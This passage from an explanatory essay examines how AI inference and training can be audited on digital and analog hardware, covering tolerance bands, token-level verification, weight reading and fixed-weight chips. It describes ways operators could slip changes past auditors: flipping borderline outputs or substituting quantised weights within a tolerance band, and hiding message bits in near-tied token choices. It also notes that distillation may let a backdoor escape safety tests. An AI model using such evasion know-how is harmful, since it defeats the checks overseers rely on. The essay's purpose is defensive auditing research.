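Providers often use different GPUs and their own software, and few want to slow down their servers for an auditor. Some audits therefore use a tolerance band, a range of differences that the auditor accepts as harmless. A 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, contrasts Gensyn's exact replay with the tolerance-based system in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025). The survey also mentions systems that replace floating-point numbers with integers, which changes the model's arithmetic.

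Yao and colleagues set a separate band of acceptable differences for each operation in a network. They run 50 inputs on several types of GPU, record how far the results of each operation differ, and triple these differences for safety. A provider then runs the model with its usual fast software. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, this took only 0.3 percent longer. Anyone who recalculates an answer and finds a difference outside the band can start a dispute. As in Gensyn's system, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation. If a simple check of the largest possible rounding error does not settle it, a committee repeats the operation and votes, which works only if most of its members are honest.

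Karvonen and colleagues check a language model's finished text. Software usually picks each token at random by adding a random number to every candidate token's score and taking the highest total. A provider and a verifier that use the same seed add the same random numbers, so they should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own. If the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "know" and 12.30 for "have", a provider that picked "have" probably rounded differently. If the provider picked a token with a total of 9, something else is wrong. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs.

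The test needed about 300 tokens to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens at 8-bit precision. In a second version, the provider also sends a few numbers that summarise the activations, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But this version cannot show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could produce the text some other way and calculate the matching activations afterwards. Both versions require the verifier to have the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model without the developer's help.

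### What fits inside the band

A dishonest operator can change the computation in any way that keeps the results within the auditor's tolerance. Suppose the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.001 from the two-weight network of the first section, which outputs yes when its sum is above 0.27. If the correct sum is 0.2695, the operator can report 0.2705 and turn a no into a yes. In general, the operator can decide any case whose correct sum is closer to the threshold than the tolerance.

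In a network with many layers, small changes might also add up. Yao and colleagues tested this with a program that tried to change the network's answer by altering the result of every operation while staying within each band. With the measured bands, it never succeeded on any of three networks, even when they tripled the bands. With bands based on the largest rounding error theoretically possible, which can be hundreds of times wider, it succeeded in up to 59 percent of attempts on BERT, an older language model. A less cautious calculation, which assumes that rounding errors partly cancel, reduced this to zero for BERT and to at most 2.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Bands wide enough to allow every possible rounding error may therefore be too wide to stop a dishonest provider. The result for measured bands is encouraging, but it covers only one type of attack.

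The width of the band also depends on which runs the auditor counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two GPU types for a 30-billion-parameter model, their standard test could no longer reliably detect a slightly raised temperature, or a bug that picked one token in a hundred at random from the top two. The test detected both changes when the provider and the verifier used the same hardware. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also helped. One widely used program for running models differed from the reference about as much as the version with 8-bit intermediate results did, so they left that program out of the honest group. They note that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

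An operator could also use the band to send hidden messages. If the operator can choose freely between two nearly tied options for one token in 50, a million tokens can carry 20,000 hidden bits, which is enough for a password but far too little to leak a large model quickly.

### Three kinds of analog chip

How much of this carries over to analog hardware depends on how the chip got its weights.

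| What an auditor may want | Loaded from a reference model | Fine-tuned in place | Learned in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash that identifies the model | For the intended weights | For the starting weights | None |
| Identical copies | Of the reference model | Of the starting model | None |
| Exact replay of the training | Yes, if it took place on digital hardware | Up to the start of fine-tuning | No |
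| A check of the chip's outputs | Against the reference model, with a wide band | Against earlier outputs of the same chip | Against earlier outputs of the same chip |
| A return to a saved state | By rewriting, with new programming errors | Approximately | Approximately |

If a chip is loaded from a reference model, auditors can replay the model's training, hash its weights and experiment on digital copies, but what they learn applies to the chip only as far as the chip matches the model. Checking the chip itself requires a tolerance that covers programming errors, read noise and drift. Yao and colleagues found that differences between GPUs are typically a hundred-thousandth or less. If each weight of the two-weight network can be off by 0.01, the sum can be off by 0.018.

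A band this wide can hide a different model. Suppose the operator rounds the weights to 15 equally spaced levels between −0.5 and 0.5, which takes 4 bits per weight. The weight 0.5 stays the same, but −0.3 becomes −0.286. The sum rises from 0.26 to 0.271, so the answer changes to yes, and an auditor with a band of 0.018 would accept it. On a digital server, 300 tokens are enough to expose this kind of substitution. Testing more inputs on the analog chip may not help much, because programming errors, like rounding errors, stay the same from one input to the next. Measuring that particular chip's weights after writing would help more, because the band would then only have to cover the measurement error and any later changes.

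When engineers fine-tune a model in place, they can hash adjustments stored in digital circuits, such as recalibrated layers that rescale the outputs, but not changes to the analog devices themselves.

An auditor can test the behaviour of a chip that learned in place, but can compare it only with the chip's own past behaviour. Nobody can replay a disputed training step exactly, because each weight change depended on noisy voltages that will not recur. If the chip digitises those voltages, the operator could log them, and an auditor could check that every change followed the learning rule. But the auditor would have to trust the log. A dishonest trainer could choose every measurement in it, as long as each looked like plausible noise, whereas in the exact digital replay a dishonest trainer can choose only the outcome of a few borderline roundings per step.

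### Reading values from a running chip

The position of the analog-to-digital converters determines how much an auditor can see inside an analog chip. If the chip digitises the results of each layer, an auditor can record them at the converter's precision, often 6 to 8 bits. The chip produces these digital values anyway, so recording them doesn't disturb the computation. The separate products within a column are harder to measure because their currents merge in the wire. An auditor would have to stop normal operation and switch on one row at a time.

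If signals stay analog between layers, designers have to build in measuring points, and these can affect the computation. A 1-megaohm meter connected to a point with a source resistance of 10 kiloohms lowers the voltage there by about 1 percent. A photonic chip has to divert some of its light to a detector, which leaves less for the next layer. Permanent measuring points would at least make the effect constant, so training could allow for it.

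An auditor can also read the stored weights, one device at a time. In the simulated chips from the first section, the conductances span 100 microsiemens and the read noise is between 1 and 10 microsiemens. Averaging 100 independent readings would reduce the noise to between 0.1 and 1 microsiemens, or 0.1 to 1 percent of the span. At 250 nanoseconds per reading, 100 readings of each of the 140 million devices in IBM's speech network would take only about an hour, or much less if the chip reads many columns at once. The readings should do little damage. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many types of memory need a much higher voltage for writing than for reading. Some devices might still shift after very many readings, so a careful auditor would measure a sample again at the end.

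However, a hash of these readings can't identify the chip, because a second reading would differ in some of the last digits and its hash would be completely different. Auditors would have to decide whether two sets of readings are close enough, which again means choosing a tolerance.

### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" for learning that is lost when its chip fails. He accepts this drawback because such hardware could save energy. Wright and colleagues quote him as saying that for a trillion-parameter network running on a few watts, "mortal computation may be the only option".

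Weights copied from such a chip do not work well on another, because they compensate for the first chip's flaws. Suppose the second input of a two-weight chip always arrives 10 percent too weak. Training might then set the second weight to −0.333 instead of −0.3. On a chip without this flaw, the same weights would give an output of 0.233 instead of 0.26.

The knowledge can still pass to another device by imitation. A new network, the student, receives the same inputs as the old one, and training adjusts its weights until its outputs match. This works even if the two devices have nothing in common, but it is slow. A classifier with ten categories returns ten scores per picture, or 80 bits if each score has 8 bits. At 8 bits each, the 527,000 weights in the last two layers of the small classifier from the first section contain about 4.2 million bits, as many as the scores for 52,700 pictures.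 This comparison is rough because the student doesn't need to recover every weight, but copying the weights as a file would take less than a second.

Imitation is also a weak basis for an audit. The student learns to match its teacher on the inputs chosen for training. If the teacher fails on one accent, or has a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase, the student may not inherit the flaw, and a safety test of the student would then miss it. Evaluators also can't work in parallel on the original, because there is only one. They would have to take turns, and the chip might drift between the first evaluation and the last.

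### Moving a learned network to another chip

An analog network can arguably be copied, though doing so takes a lot of work. Engineers can read the conductances, write them into a second chip and fine-tune that chip until it performs well. If they have measured the first chip's flaws, they can correct for those too. In the example above, someone who knew about the weak input would copy the second weight as −0.3.

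Engineers can also train a network so that small differences between chips affect it less. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies this in optical networks, including one in which electric currents set the weights by heating tiny rings that filter light. The rings are so sensitive that, in earlier work by the same group, a temperature change of 0.2 degrees lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from a theoretical 99 percent to 67 percent.

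Ordinary training looks for settings $\Theta$ (here, the currents) with a low loss $L$. The new method also penalises settings at which a small change would quickly increase the loss:

$$L(\Theta) + \alpha \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta} \right\rVert.$$

Calculating this penalty directly would take a lot of computation, so each training step uses a shortcut. The software moves the settings a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates how to reduce the loss from there, and applies that correction to the original settings. Over time, this moves the settings into a region where the loss is also low at nearby settings.

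The largest curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises around the final settings, was 746.8 after ordinary training and 1.17 with the new method. Near the minimum, a shift of $d$ in the most sensitive direction adds about half the curvature times $d^2$ to the loss. A shift of 0.1 would therefore add about 3.7 after ordinary training and 0.006 with the new method.

Xu and colleagues report that settings trained in this way on one device work on others of the same design without loss of accuracy. In their simulations, networks trained on one device in the usual way were even more sensitive to being moved to another than networks trained in software. This supports the reply to Hinton, but only for networks trained with copying in mind. The ring experiment also used only a four-by-four grid of rings, while a language model would need billions of weights. Two chips with the same settings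 can be equally accurate but give different answers, so each chip would still need its own tests.

An auditor can still get a file of learned values from the optical networks, even though they learn in place. The learned values are currents, which a digital controller has to store to apply them. The auditor can hash this list and check later that nobody has changed it. However, the same list produces somewhat different weights on every device, and on a single device as the temperature changes, so the hash identifies the settings but not the exact function the chip computes.

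### Networks fixed in the hardware

Wright and colleagues propose a physical foundation model, a device that would run one large trained network with its weights permanently set at the factory. In their main example, the weights are tiny variations in a piece of glass, and pulses of light carry out the computation as they pass through. They estimate that a glass fibre one millimetre wide and one metre long could hold a trillion weights and use about a ten-thousandth of the energy of a digital system. They stress that such devices are hypothetical and that these calculations are rough.

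The start-up Taalas has already made a digital chip, HC1, with the text model Llama 3.1 8B built into it. HC1 reportedly runs the model about ten times as fast as a GPU, using about a tenth of the power.

Fixed weights offer some protection against tampering, because an attacker who breaks into the computer cannot rewrite them. But Wright and colleagues expect most such devices to need programmable circuits before or after the fixed part, and perhaps a small share of adjustable weights. They note that adjusting a few weights can have a large effect on a network's behaviour. An attacker would presumably target the programmable parts first, so an operator should hash them and check them regularly. A buyer also has to trust the factory to put the right weights in the glass. Wright and colleagues consider it practically impossible to reverse-engineer the analog devices at microscopic scale, so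 nobody could confirm the weights by inspection.

The same permanence makes mistakes hard to correct. If a digital model gives dangerous instructions, its developer can retrain it and send out a new file. The owner of a fixed device can filter its inputs and outputs, retrain the programmable layers around it, or replace the device or one of its modules. Wright and colleagues envision a new generation about once a year, which would be a long wait for an urgent correction. They also expect machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing particular knowledge from a trained model, to be difficult.

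Analog copies would differ from one another from the start, and radiation or repeated heating and cooling could change them further. Wright and colleagues suggest regular inspections, as for cars, but say nobody yet knows which failures to look for. They also consider varying the copies on purpose, so that a large system could combine devices with different strengths. Such variation would make auditing harder, because testing one copy would reveal less about the others.

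Wright and colleagues, who describe themselves as physicists and "far from experts" in AI safety, also see an advantage for oversight. A network with fixed weights cannot learn after manufacture, and its copies cannot pool what they experience, as copies of a digital model can. Most learning would happen between generations, when people could check the new training data and test the next model before building it. But this advantage comes from fixing the weights, so a digital chip with built-in weights offers it too. Copies of that chip should also all compute the same function, so an auditor who has the weight file can check any of them by replay.
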